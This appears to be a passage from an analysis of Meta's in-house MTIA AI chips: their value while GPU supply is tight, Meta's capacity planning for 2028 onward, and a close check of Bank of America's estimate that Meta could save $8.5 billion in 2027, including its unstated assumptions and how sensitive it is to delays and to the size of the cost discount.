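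While supply is this tight, an MTIA chip can therefore add to Meta's computing power rather than simply replace a GPU the company would otherwise have bought. If the chip is late, Meta can lose that computing power and whatever it would have earned, so the delivery date matters more than a comparison of chip prices suggests. Li similarly said that Meta values capacity in general more in the near term than later on.

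Li mentioned custom silicon as part of Meta's plans for 2028 and beyond, and expected it to provide "long-term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage". The leverage presumably comes from having an alternative when Meta negotiates with chip vendors. This could help Meta even if MTIA's share stays small, but outsiders would struggle to measure the benefit.

She also declined to forecast capital spending for 2027 when an analyst asked about the reported doubling of capacity. She said infrastructure planning was "highly dynamic". Meta is securing land and power for 2028 onward but wants to decide later which chips to buy, so it has not yet decided how much MTIA hardware to order after MTIA 500.

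### The forecast of $8.5 billion in savings

Bank of America estimates that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips. A key point at the top of Duprey's article describes this figure as a Meta target, but the body makes clear that it is an outside estimate.

The bank assumes that Meta spends about $200 billion on its own new capacity in 2027, that 60% of this goes on chips, and that MTIA chips cost about 40% less than their alternatives. Duprey writes that these assumptions multiply to the $8.5 billion, but they don't:

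- Spending on chips is 60% of $200 billion, or $120 billion.
- Saving 40% on all of it would come to $48 billion.
- To save $8.5 billion, Meta would have to replace about $21 billion worth of other companies' chips, which is 18% of the $120 billion.

Duprey's explanation leaves out an assumption, which is probably that MTIA makes up about 18% of Meta's new chips. That share of five or six gigawatts is 0.9 to 1.1 gigawatts, close to what Meta has committed to deploying in the 12 months from September 2026. The estimate therefore seems to use a realistic volume.

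The discount is less certain. Meta measured a total cost 44% lower with MTIA 200 than with GPUs, but that was for recommendation models, and MTIA 200 is an older chip without HBM. Duprey also quotes Broadcom's Hock Tan, whose company sells custom chips, as claiming that they outperform GPUs at half the cost. If MTIA were only 20% cheaper, the saving would fall to about $4.3 billion. It would fall by the same amount if half of the chips arrived too late for 2027, and to just over $2 billion if both happened.

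MTIA 500 is due at the end of 2027, so it can contribute little to the savings forecast for that year. Nearly all of those savings would have to come from MTIA 400 and 450, and a delay of a few months to either chip would move part of the savings into 2028.

It is also unclear whether the bank subtracted the cost of developing the chips. Even the full $8.5 billion would be only about 4% of the $200 billion the bank expects Meta to spend. Meta still has reason to want it. In the third quarter of 2026, its costs rose 68% from a year earlier and its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%, partly because of legal settlements. Capital spending nearly doubled over the same period, according to Gerut.
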